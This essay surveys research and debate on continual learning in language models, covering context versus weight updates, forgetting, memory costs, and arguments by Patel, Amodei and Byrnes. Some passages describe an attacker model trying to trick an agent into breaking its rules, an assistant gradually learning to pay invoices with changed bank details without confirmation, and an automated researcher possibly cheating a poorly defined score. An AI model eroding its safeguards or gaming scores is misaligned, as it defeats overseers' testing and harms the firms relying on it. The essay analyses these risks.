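The strongest result for weight updates comes from *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a service that trains an agent's weights while people use the agent. In the test, Qwen3-8B had to obey a set of rules in its instructions while another model tried to trick it into breaking one. The attacker had three tries per scenario and adjusted each new try based on the result of the last. The system faced 100 scenarios in five groups of 20.

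| Method | Success on groups not yet reached | Success on all groups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2% |
| Context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% |

Fallah and colleagues left out GRPO because events in real use happen only once. PPO and REINFORCE++, which are related to GRPO, can learn from a single attempt. To get more from each attempt, their system stores it and reuses it in later training steps. SDPO's final score was 45.3 per cent when attempts expired after one step and 75.2 per cent when they lasted for 50 steps.

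By the end, the system had trained on all the scenarios, so the final score reflects both learning and familiarity with those scenarios. The first column is a better measure of what carries over to new scenarios, and there SDPO still did more than twice as well as keeping experience in context.

### What differed between the tests

| Study | What there was to learn | What the context held | Better method |
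|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | How four working environments are organized | Full records of past attempts | Context, with a small benefit from adding GRPO |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | New subjects, changed facts, weak trends | Instructions or a playbook | Varied, often weights |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Invented facts and what follows from them | All or much of the data | Context, unless training included inferences |
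| Fallah and colleagues | How to keep to rules under attack | Feedback on earlier attacks | Weights |

Keeping experience in context worked best when the model could read it and apply it directly. A record of an earlier repair shows where the files are, which the model needs to know for the next repair. A record of an earlier attack is less useful because the next scenario has different rules and the attacker only has to find one weak point. The defender has to acquire a habit of putting its instructions first, and training seems better suited to this than context.

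Fallah and colleagues also limited the context method to 20,000 tokens, about a quarter of the limit in Mirtaheri and colleagues' test, and dropped the oldest feedback when the space ran out. A higher limit might have helped, but the model performed slightly worse at the end than at the start with this method, so lack of space may not have been the main problem.

SDPO's results are harder to explain. It was the best method against attacks and the worst across the four working environments, probably in part because the hints differed. After each failure against an attacker, the copy learned from the hint that the message had been an attack and that its instructions took priority, which is useful in every scenario. In the code library, the hint might be a repair to a different function from the one in the next task. SDPO also benefited in the attack test from heavy reuse of attempts, which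 Mirtaheri and colleagues' version lacked.

All the models in these four studies were small or are now old. A stronger model might use its context better and might also write better training material for itself.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Weight updates can damage abilities that have nothing to do with the new lesson. A tiny example shows how. Suppose a program has two weights, a and b, and calculates

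output = a × first input + b × second input

Both weights start at 1, so the inputs (1, 1) correctly give 2. Now the program has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, training on this example changes only a, which rises to 3. The new answer is right, but (1, 1) now gives 4. The program has forgotten the first example because both examples use the weight a.

The model can get both answers right, with a at 3 and b at −1, and training on the two examples together would find these values. This is the idea behind rehearsal, in which developers mix old material into new training. Rehearsal is harder with a language model because it has too many abilities to rehearse after every update, and a customer normally doesn't have its original training data.

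In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan describes tests of another idea, that training may be able to change the weights more selectively if a model can tell from its context which task it is doing. Small sets of extra weights, like those in Mirtaheri and colleagues' test, can also reduce forgetting.

Practitioners still report problems with repeated weight updates. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel interviewed John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, whose companies all train models. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese report on the conversation, O'Neill said that a model begins to lose general abilities after several hundred small updates for one company or one task, whether the developer trains it on correct answers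 or has it imitate a teacher. Reinforcement learning preserves these abilities better because it changes the weights very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

Millidge described this as a tension between plasticity and stability. A model that keeps training from the same starting point eventually stops improving, so developers go back and train a new base model. The three expected new versions to arrive more and more often, perhaps eventually every hour, and thought this would effectively solve the problem.

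These are reports from experience, without published measurements, but the four comparisons do little to contradict them. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, each stage involved only about 16 training steps. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' database series, GRPO ran for 352 steps and still improved the results, but they didn't check whether the model had got worse at other tasks, such as writing letters. Keeping experience in context can also lead to losses. In Fallah and colleagues' test, the context method fell 8.9 points below its earlier best scores, while SDPO fell 4.2 points below its own.

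### Google's sleep framework

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to move knowledge from a model's context into its weights without overwriting older knowledge. The paper compares today's models to people with Henry Molaison's kind of amnesia. Under the proposal, a model alternates between "wake" periods, when it takes in new material, and "sleep" periods, when it takes in little or nothing and reorganizes what it has.

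The model has several blocks of weights that change at different speeds. A fast block picks up recent material but soon has to make room for more. Before that happens, the model goes through the following steps:

1. The software calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next, slower block and freezes the rest.
3. It trains the new weights so that the model will behave after the update as it did before. The old version acts as the teacher and writes the practice text. The new version learns to match the teacher's probabilities, and earns rewards for continuing the text in a similar way.
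4. The software applies the update, switches on the new weights in the slower block, and clears any that earlier sleeps had added to the fast one.
5. In a stage called dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned, with some unrelated knowledge mixed in. Copies of the model train on the most promising pieces, and the model learns to write more of the kind that improves a copy's performance.

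The freezing in the second step protects old knowledge. In the two-weight example, this would be like leaving a and b unchanged and adding a third weight for the new lesson.

One experiment tested whether a model could answer questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see:

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary training on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
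| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

The dreaming stage builds on SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training material. Most of the improvement comes from that material, which fits what Lampinen and colleagues found about adding inferences to the training data. The rest of the framework adds only two or three points over SEAL.

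A translation test is more relevant to forgetting. Models learned Manchu and Kalamang, either separately or one after the other. An ordinary model's scores fell sharply when it learned both in sequence through its context. A model with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well learning them in sequence as it did learning each language alone. The framework also raised Qwen3-8B's score on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition from 73.8 to 79.2 per cent. On a set of only eight grid puzzles, it solved 80 per cent, against 72.5 per cent for SEAL.

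Two languages and 200 passages fall far short of the hundreds of separate updates that O'Neill described. The model also needs room for the new weights. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building in spare weights and keeping them switched off until they are used in a sleep, so the supply is limited unless the model can clear and reuse them.

### Evaluating a model that keeps changing

If the remedies work, they make it harder to vouch for a model, because developers test it before release and the results describe the weights it has at that point. In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan argues that many techniques for evaluation and alignment (getting a model to act as intended) assume a single, unchanging base model.

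Suppose the developer of the clerk's assistant has checked that it won't pay an invoice with new bank details until someone confirms them. The assistant then trains every night on the day's work. Most suppliers who change their bank details are honest, and the clerk approves their new details, so the assistant may gradually learn to pay without asking. The original test would then no longer show how the firm's current model behaves.

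Saved notes can change behaviour too. When Mirtaheri and colleagues gave agents working in the file system the records saved in the other three environments, the agents did worse than with no records. But a tester can read the notes, and deleting them restores the model the developer tested. Removing extra weights also restores it if the developer has kept them separate, though in both cases the assistant loses what it has learned.

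The alternative is to test every new version. O'Neill said Cursor does something like this when it updates its coding model every five hours, running internal tests on each update and discarding it if it is no better. That is manageable for one model that all customers share. A developer that trained separate weights every night for each of a thousand customers would have a thousand new models to evaluate every day.

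## Two jobs: working in a codebase and editing for one employer

A developer would maintain a thousand separate models only if its customers needed assistants that learned each firm's work better than notes allow. Dwarkesh Patel has argued since 2025 that most office jobs need learning of that kind, though he has changed his mind about how soon AI will be capable of it. Dario Amodei thinks broad training and a long context may be nearly enough. They have argued mainly about two jobs: programming in a company's existing code, which models already do well, and editing video for Patel's podcast, which Patel says they don't do well.

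### The saxophone lesson

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, describes spending more than a hundred hours on AI tools for producing his podcast. He wanted them to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post online and help write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 on these tasks, even though short tasks with text as both input and output should suit a language model very well.

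A person who started at that level would improve. Patel's editors became very good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking hard about what the audience responds to and what excites their employer. He found no way to give a model the same broad feedback, and rewriting the prompt repeatedly produced far less improvement than he saw in people.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the instructions, tries to play and also fails, so the teacher adds to them. No student will play well at the first attempt, however good the instructions become.

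The models did learn within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs. After he rewrote the text and showed the model his version, its suggestions became good, but by the next session it had lost what it learned. Automatic summaries of long sessions didn't solve the problem. Claude Code would often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

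Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, AI would have eliminated less than a quarter of white-collar jobs. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well after six months as a person would. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him that models lack the ability to learn after deployment, according to the publication Transformer.

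The saxophone analogy understates how useful notes can be, because its students are all beginners and playing an instrument depends on movements that are hard to put into words. A language model can write competently before it reads any notes, so it is more like a professional saxophonist standing in with an unfamiliar band. A note that the singer always comes in late after the second verse would help that player a great deal, though no note would fully convey the band's sense of timing. How well notes can replace experience in an office depends on what the model has to learn there.

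### Reading the code instead of working on it for months

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked when an AI could pick up what his editors learn in their first six months. Amodei answered partly by pointing to programming, where a new programmer may need months to understand how a company's code fits together, but a model can read the code into its context and start work. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves, and that users rarely complain that the model hasn't spent a year at the company.

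Amodei's wider argument is that breadth of knowledge and in-context learning, which models already have, may be enough. A trained model knows more than any one person about subjects as different as baseball and electronics. Amodei compared in-context learning to a slightly weaker and shorter-lived form of human learning on the job. A context of a million words would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought breadth and context would get at least most of the way to a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a vast number of AI systems as able as Nobel Prize winners, and might get all the way. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and Amodei saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

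Patel objected that programming is a special case because the codebase serves as a memory outside the programmer's head, and he didn't know how many other jobs had one. Amodei replied that Patel had granted the main point. If reading the code gives a model everything a person needed months to learn, the model has learned it in context.

Amodei's example shows that reading can replace months of experience in at least one skilled job, but not how many jobs are like that. Code is an unusually complete record because a computer has to run it, so it must specify everything the program does. But a podcast can go out every week without anyone writing down how the editor chose the cuts.

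Code can include a change without the reason for it, as in Patel's example of the lost improvement. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests putting the reason in a comment next to the code, as human programmers do. The model would then see the reason whenever it was about to remove the improvement.

### What an editor has to find out

Amodei's plan for the editing job was that a model would operate a computer as a person does. It would go through Patel's earlier interviews and the history of edits, read what people said about the interviews online, and put questions to Patel and his staff. One can estimate how far this would get by sorting an editor's knowledge according to where it comes from:

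| Source | What an editor might learn from it | How a fixed-weight model could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing records | The show's usual pace, the kinds of passage that editors cut | Read or watch them before starting |
| Questions | How long clips should be, what a guest wants left out | Ask, and save the answers |
| Feedback on its own edits | Which digressions Patel enjoys, what keeps viewers watching | Try something, see the reaction and save both |

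A model could learn a lot from the records. If the team has kept its raw recordings, the model can compare each one with the published episode to see what the editor kept and cut. But the comparison won't show whether the editor cut five minutes because they were dull or because the guest asked. If the model guesses the wrong reason, it will make bad cuts in later episodes.

The model could ask questions, which Patel's saxophone students can't do, but employers can't always answer them. Someone who wants "the most interesting parts" may not realize he dislikes clips that start mid-argument until he sees a draft. Nobody on the staff knows for certain how viewers will react to a new format.

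The editor has to learn this last kind of information in deployment, because it doesn't exist until the work has begun. The model's weights don't necessarily have to change, though. The harness can save each draft with Patel's reaction, and the model can read them before its next edit. Nobody would have to describe Patel's taste in words, just as Patel didn't have to describe his writing style to the model that learned it from four paragraphs. But full examples take up far more room than rules.

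### Fifteen million tokens

Suppose an assistant keeps everything it reads and writes at work, and that this comes to 30,000 tokens a day, or a little over 20,000 words. After 500 working days, which is about two years, it has

30,000 × 500 = 15 million tokens

This is fifteen times as much as a million-token context window can hold. A larger window would need a great deal of memory, because of the way attention works. In each layer, the model stores two lists of numbers for every token in the context. One list, the key, helps to determine which later tokens will draw on this one, and the other, the value, is the information they receive. Engineers call the whole store the key-value cache. Its size is

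bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The heads are parts of a layer that do this matching in parallel. Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each. For each token, every head stores a key and a value, each made up of 128 numbers that take 2 bytes apiece. The total is 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes, per token. Patel's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* uses the same figure.

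| Working days | Tokens | Size of the cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 9.8 gigabytes |
| 125 (six months) | 3.75 million | 1.2 terabytes |
| 500 (two years) | 15 million | 4.9 terabytes |

The model's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the cache for two years of text would need 35 times as much memory as the model itself. It would fill 62 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, for one assistant. With ordinary attention, the model would also have to read the entire cache for every token it writes. Llama 3 couldn't handle a text this long, so the calculation only illustrates the scale.

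Training stores information far more compactly than the cache does. Meta trained this model on 15 trillion tokens, a million times as many as in the assistant's two years of text, and the result fits in those 140 gigabytes. Patel calculates that this is 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less than the cache uses. He sees this as a reason to move lasting lessons into the weights. People get better at a job by retaining a few insights rather than a transcript of every day, and he thinks this compression helps them generalize.

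Engineers can reduce the hardware needed. Some methods compress the cache, and others let the model use only part of it at a time. If they shrank the cache to a tenth of its size, two years would fit on seven chips. Amodei told Patel that long context was an engineering problem, not a research problem. He said developers have to train models on longer texts and then find room for the cache when people use the models. An assistant can also save short notes instead of keeping everything.

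Video makes the problem much worse. According to Patel's essay, an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so 15 million tokens would hold five three-hour recordings. An assistant could work from transcripts, but it would miss a guest's smile or an awkward pause, which editors look for.

A model may also use a context poorly even when it fits in the window. Amodei attributes this to developers training a model on short contexts and then offering longer ones. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post that favours the note-taking approach, newer models are getting better at retrieving details from dense text across long windows, but they differ in how well they ignore irrelevant material. In the author's experience, the open model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note from the start of its context, while Claude ignored it.

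Learning an employer's taste is harder than retrieving a detail, because the evidence is scattered across hundreds of reactions, some of which the employer has since reversed. A test of whether a model can find one sentence in a long document doesn't measure this ability. Patel forecast in June that by the end of 2027, models might be able to use enough context well to cover a week of work with someone. That would be useful progress, but far short of the six months that the editor's job calls for, let alone two years.

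### Better preparation, or a model for each firm

Mowshowitz thinks that much of the trouble comes from poor set-up. If four paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could begin every session with a collection of such examples. A model also has other advantages over the saxophone students. It can use tools, and its user can put it in the same situation as many times as necessary. In a later post, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz says that outside programming, a lack of context was holding models back more than a lack of intelligence, and that work could quickly fix much of that problem.

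Employers also put far more into training people than Patel put into his tools. Mowshowitz accepts an estimate from Claude Opus that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, and that a little under half of the learning happens on the job. Few firms have tried putting as much into an AI assistant.

This is a good answer to Patel's complaint about essays, since examples of his writing already existed. It is less convincing for six months of editing, because somebody has to keep choosing new examples as the show changes. If Patel does this himself, he is doing part of the assistant's learning for it. If the assistant chooses them from its own successes and failures, it is learning in deployment, which the set-up makes possible.

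A firm could instead have a model trained for its own work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that training on examples, with a little reinforcement learning, would probably fix models' weaknesses on Patel's podcast tasks. Greenblatt also thought that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but Greenblatt regarded both as differences of degree. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* reports that a start-up called Engram is trying to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model has the knowledge of the company that an employee gains over several years.

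In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model to do it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist's job includes many other small tasks of this sort, which change from day to day. Training a model separately for each task would not be worthwhile, whereas a human assistant only needs to be told what to look for.

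The objection is strongest when engineers must design each training process by hand. It would matter less if a model could run the training itself, or if the biologist could put twenty labelled slides into the model's context and get good results.

Separate weights are also expensive to run. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory each time it produces a token, but one reading can serve many conversations at once. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when producing more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A large company with many employees and agents could keep its own version that busy. One person with a private version might need over a hundred times as much computation for the same work. A small set of extra weights on top of a shared model would avoid most of this cost, if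 it can hold enough of what the firm needs.

A specialized model still needs to learn on the job as an editor. A model trained once on the show's archive starts with better information about the records, but it has had no feedback on its own edits. If the developer repeats the training every month with the latest reactions, the model is learning in deployment through updates to its weights.

### Months in one workplace

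Claude led more than 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to figures in Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. This increase is not good evidence of learning on the job, because Anthropic released several better models over those months, each in effect replacing the one before.

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* says that when the model stays the same, often someone corrects the prompt after a mistake and closes the complaint, but the same kind of mistake comes back later. The system collects logs and documents, but it is often no better on day 500 than on day one. This is a commentator's judgement, unsupported by measurements, though it matches Patel's experience.

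John Schulman told Patel in September that people are amazed by each new model, but that it starts to feel dumb after a month or so. Opinions of a good new employee usually rise over time. Users may also be giving the model harder work as they get used to it, in which case their disappointment is weak evidence about whether it has improved.

Users' impressions are a poor guide to how much an AI helps them. In the February interview, Patel cited a study from the year before of experienced programmers working on projects they knew well. They felt more productive with AI, but by his account they got about 20 per cent less done. Amodei replied that at Anthropic the gains were unambiguous. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in that study, but people could be just as wrong about whether an assistant has learned their business.

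Patel's team now uses an assistant for part of the job he was describing. When an editor posts a rough cut, Grok Bot reads the transcript, matches Patel's comments to the right moments and suggests edits based on a file of his preferences. It also proposes clips, so his editors don't have to sort through hours of footage. This account comes from a paid advertisement on the podcast's page and doesn't indicate whether the suggestions improve over time. It does suggest that written preferences help with some of an editor's work, while people still do the rest.

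A firm could measure how much the assistant improves over six months by keeping the model and its software unchanged. Each week, the employer would compare the assistant's edit of a recording with a fresh copy's edit of the same recording, without knowing which was which. A human editor who started on the same day would show how quickly a person learns the job.

### A researcher that can't edit video

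Patel still thinks AI systems will need to learn on the job, but he no longer thinks people will have to work out how. In December 2025, he called it "super implausible" that developers might first build an automated AI researcher and let millions of copies solve the problem of learning. The researcher, he argued, would itself lack the learning abilities that children have. He thought then that learning as good as a person's might take another five to ten years.

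In his June 2026 essay, he looked for a solution in the work that models already do for customers. He estimated that an AI company uses between 30 and 50 per cent of its computing power to run its models, which learn almost nothing from that work. Yet models encounter real organizations, and make the mistakes that matter there, only when customers use them. Reinforcement learning would need repeated attempts at the same task, and a developer cannot set those up for an election campaign or a new business.

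The obstacle is the number of examples that training needs. Cursor's autocomplete learns from over 400 million requests a day, and all of them help it learn which edits programmers accept. A week of work at one firm provides far less data, and the lessons apply only there. Patel suggested that the model first learn from the week's work in its context. If the user approved of the results, the developer would use self-distillation to move the lessons into the weights. More speculatively, the model might build a simulation of the workplace and practise in it. He imagined that by the end of 2027, this kind of learning might be the main way AI improves.

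In August, he repeated that models couldn't do whole jobs as well as people if they could carry only notes from one session to the next. He extended the saxophone story to an endless line of students and said that no text they wrote would let the next student play well right away. He also said that once a model has learned a company's business in its weights, switching to a competitor's model would be like firing an employee with months of experience and training a new one.

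By 13 November, his forecast had changed, and he expected AI systems to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Progress in mathematics had persuaded him that models could do brilliant work wherever they could check their results, and he thought AI research was largely of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies AI forecasts, had made a similar argument in reply to Patel's 2025 essay. He expected AI systems to speed up research so much that flexible learning, which might otherwise arrive in 2032, would come within months.

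In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still regards GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence because it can't be his video editor, even though it can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. But he expects models that are good at AI research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects the systems at the end of that year to be general in the way that people are.

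On this view, a model must be able to learn on the job to count as generally intelligent. But a model that can't do the editor's job because it lacks this ability could still find the method that lets its successor do it. Today's models can't learn this way, so by this standard they aren't yet general, but that doesn't mean general models are far off.

The argument depends on AI research being more like programming than like editing. In some ways it clearly is, since researchers work in code and keep records of their experiments, and a model can read both. But human researchers also develop a feel for which experiments are worth running, partly from years of seeing their ideas fail. Patel answers that persistence and wide knowledge can make up for much of a model's lack of this feel. He also cites a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, in which they found that better data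 explained more of the progress in the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. Most of the improvements in data came from better filtering and from text that models had written. Researchers could make these improvements without being experts in any of the subjects the models learned.

Cindy Wu, one of the people whose objections Patel answers, thinks he has skipped the hard part, deciding what to measure. An automated researcher can improve a score only if somebody has defined one, and it may cheat if the score is poorly defined. Patel proposes several scores, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters a new video game. The second may no longer help much, since Astra has already mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 but still can't do the editing job Patel would hire it for. A better measure would be how many drafts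 a model needs to see before it can predict an employer's verdict on the next one. Researchers could test that with simulated employers who have hidden tastes, but they would need real employers to check whether the simulation was realistic.

Even if automated research succeeds, it will only produce a system that learns well from an employer. Patel's opinion of next month's episode isn't in any data the researchers could train on, so the new editor would still have to show him a draft.

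## Whether a model with fixed weights can build up a new field of knowledge

Building a new field of knowledge takes far more learning than picking up one employer's taste. Over generations, scientists invent concepts and teach them to students, who use them to invent further concepts that the first generation could hardly have followed. If a fixed-weight model could do this by writing down its discoveries and reading them later, there would be little reason to require a generally intelligent system to change its weights. A model that couldn't do this might do every job that exists today and still lack an ability that people have.

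Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a model with fixed weights couldn't build up a new field of knowledge. Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed also think that an intelligent system has to keep learning, but they base their argument on the size of the world. Anyone who makes either argument now has to account for the hundreds of open mathematics problems that AI models solved in 2026.

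### Byrnes's argument about imitation

In a 2026 essay, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes bases his idea of learning on programs such as AlphaZero, which mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero has one rule for choosing its next move and another that permanently adjusts its weights to improve later moves. It starts from random weights and reaches expert play, finding strategies that nobody has shown it. Byrnes puts the human brain in the same class. He thinks such learners acquire new ways of understanding things, while longer contexts and better notes only help a language model keep track of information.

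The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. A model with a good notebook might meet that definition, but Byrnes sets a more demanding standard. He says that a large community of geniuses sealed off for a hundred years would come out with entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy, and he doubts that a sealed community of language models would.

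His argument about imitation runs roughly as follows:

1. Training on human text teaches a network to imitate people, by predicting what they would write next.
2. Once training ends, the weights stay the same. To imitate a person who is learning, the network has to reproduce the effects of that learning in its activations.
3. Serious learning takes a very long series of updates, and each depends on the ones before. Byrnes talks of millions, as when a program learns to play an Atari video game.
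4. In practice, the only way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out.
5. A transformer can't carry out another learning algorithm on that scale in its activations. If programmers add software that really does update the weights, the system learns through that software and not through imitation.

Byrnes concludes that a network can imitate a learner at a given stage, but not the learning that leads from one stage to the next. It can write like a man called Joe today, and like Joe after a month of studying an advanced area of mathematics. But it can't imitate that month of study in a way that would let it also imitate Joe spending years on a subject nobody has written about.

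The fourth and fifth steps rest on practical limits on computation, not on logical impossibility. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator could imitate the learner, because it would consider every possible program, as the theoretical agent AIXI does, and would eventually find the learner's program and run it. Training a transformer, however, finds only the best imitation that a transformer can compute.

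### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes also claims that a model can't use a whole set of unfamiliar concepts just by reading about them. He proposes training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed, and then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books, let alone extend the subject.

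His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. A person spends weeks learning these concepts, and her brain changes as she learns, so she comes to understand sentences that meant nothing to her at first. A fixed-weight model starts again from its first layer with every token it writes. It has to get from the text to the concept of eigenvectors within a limited number of layers, because its earlier work hasn't changed how those layers operate.

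The experiment would be a good test of this claim, but Byrnes says nobody has done it. To test the argument about imitation, he suggests an experiment that needs fewer resources. Researchers would record a learning program as it improves at a game, stop recording while it is still mediocre, and train a network to imitate the recording. If the network, with its weights now fixed, then played far better than anything in the recording, he would be wrong.

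Without tests like these, his position is hard to refute. One reader pointed out that ten years ago the same reasoning would have ruled out models that can do eight hours of an expert programmer's work, which includes getting to know an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes answered that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do such work without learning anything new. That may be true, but unless critics know in advance which achievements would count as learning, Byrnes could explain away every success as a new combination of old knowledge.

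### Whether a library can learn

Another reader asked why a system that records what it discovers and consults the record later doesn't count as a learner. If its notes came to hold a thousand textbooks' worth of new knowledge, it would seem odd to say that it had learned nothing.

Byrnes replied with a story about Grog, who lived in 30,000 BC. Someone gives Grog a thousand modern textbooks and asks him to design a cheaper laser scanner. The first sentence he reads mentions a pulsed laser, and he doesn't know what a laser is. He would need years of study before he could use the books. Byrnes thinks a language model would be in Grog's position with a science that doesn't exist yet.

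The reader is right that building up the library counts as learning in deployment, so long as it improves later work. Byrnes doesn't mind what people call it. The story does show that a library is useful only to the extent that its user can understand it, but Grog is a poor comparison for a model that already knows all of today's physics. A new science would probably begin close to an existing one, and its founder would write the first notes in terms the model already knew. The difficulty would come later, if the hundredth note made sense only to someone who had thoroughly absorbed the other 99.

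Evidence from earlier tests is mixed. Gemini 1.5 Flash used the Kalamang grammar book mainly as a phrasebook, much as Byrnes would expect. However, the later levels of ARC-AGI-3 games require players to combine rules from earlier levels, and fixed-weight models now do this very well. But linear algebra is much deeper than these games, which have perhaps a dozen rules each. Even *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues only that notes are enough for most practical purposes, which may not include founding a science.

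### Writing as a way around the layers

When a language model computes a single token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so any chain of reasoning it does without writing can have at most 80 steps. However, each token it writes is fed back into the first layer, so over 10,000 tokens a chain of reasoning could pass through 80 × 10,000 = 800,000 layers.

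Each time a model feeds its output back in as input, the information has to pass through a single token. Llama 3 chooses each token from about 128,000, so a token carries at most 17 bits of information, whereas the activations inside the model consist of thousands of numbers. The model would have to spell out a complicated new idea over many tokens, as people do when they write.

One reader argued that a model with fixed weights could build up a new field by writing explanations for itself. After working out what a matrix is, for example, it could write an explanation suited to how it reads. Its early layers could then turn that explanation into a rich internal representation, stored in the key-value cache, which later tokens could draw on. The cache would do much the same job as updated weights. Developers could also use reinforcement learning to train the model to write explanations that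 help it later.

Byrnes wasn't convinced, because he sees the model's own explanation as just more text, like another chapter of the textbook. He doesn't believe any text could enable a model that had never seen linear algebra to understand eigenvectors in a single pass through its layers.

He seems to expect too much of a single pass. Each pass only has to produce a useful next token, such as one that continues the multiplication of two particular matrices, and the model can look up the procedure as it goes. People also use theorems whose proofs they have forgotten. Still, a mathematician who had to look up every term would rarely notice that two ideas fit together, and inventing a field depends on noticing such connections. The exchange shows how a model could get around its limited number of layers, but not that it can do so well enough to invent a field.

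### Networks that learn with their weights fixed

Researchers can also train a network to learn. The established method is recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, which Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, and Yan Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI, introduced independently in 2016. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next.

Suppose the network has 100 turns on two slot machines. One pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The network isn't told which is which, but after each turn it receives its last choice and the result as input. The researchers repeat this with thousands of new pairs of machines, using reinforcement learning to adjust the weights and increase the total winnings. They then fix the weights and give the network another pair. It tries both machines and soon settles on the better one. The slow training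 has put a method of learning into the weights, and the hidden state holds what the network learns about this pair.

One of Byrnes's readers trained a small recurrent network to acquire such a method by imitation. The network trained on 50-step records of a standard method for choosing among slot machines, and it was still learning successfully at the hundredth step. This result contradicts the title of Byrnes's essay, read literally, but a hundred steps is far fewer than millions.

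Results on harder problems are less clear. OmniRL, a system trained on many randomly generated tasks, adapted to standard tests it had never seen. But the reader who brought it up conceded that it did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning programs built for those tests, and that it handles only problems with a fixed set of actions. Byrnes thinks that much research in this area confuses learning how to learn with copying what the teacher learned. For example, someone might watch a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game, and then beat it at once. That person has learned about the game but not how to work out games on their own.

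Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and a model that learns well during a long task will earn more reward. As the tasks get longer, training should favour this ability more strongly. Byrnes extends his claim to this kind of training, again because of the computation required. He accepts that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its hidden state could in principle imitate another program's billion weights, but he expects that training would never produce such a network and that running it would take far too much computation.

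The two sides therefore disagree less than the original argument suggests. If a large enough hidden state could do everything that weights can, knowledge would not have to be stored in weights. The remaining disagreement is about how much a system can store outside its weights, how fully that material can affect its calculations, and what resources this requires.

### The big world hypothesis

Javed described the "big world hypothesis" in a March 2023 talk at the University of Alberta. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent can't store the best response to every situation, so it must use approximations. An approximation that works well in one part of the world will work badly in another, so the agent does better if it keeps revising its approximations for the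 part it is in.

A courier might have a notebook with room for directions to 100 of a city's 100,000 addresses, and work in a different district of 100 addresses each week. If the courier rewrites the notebook every Monday, it can cover all of that week's deliveries, compared with an average of 0.1 per cent if it never changes.

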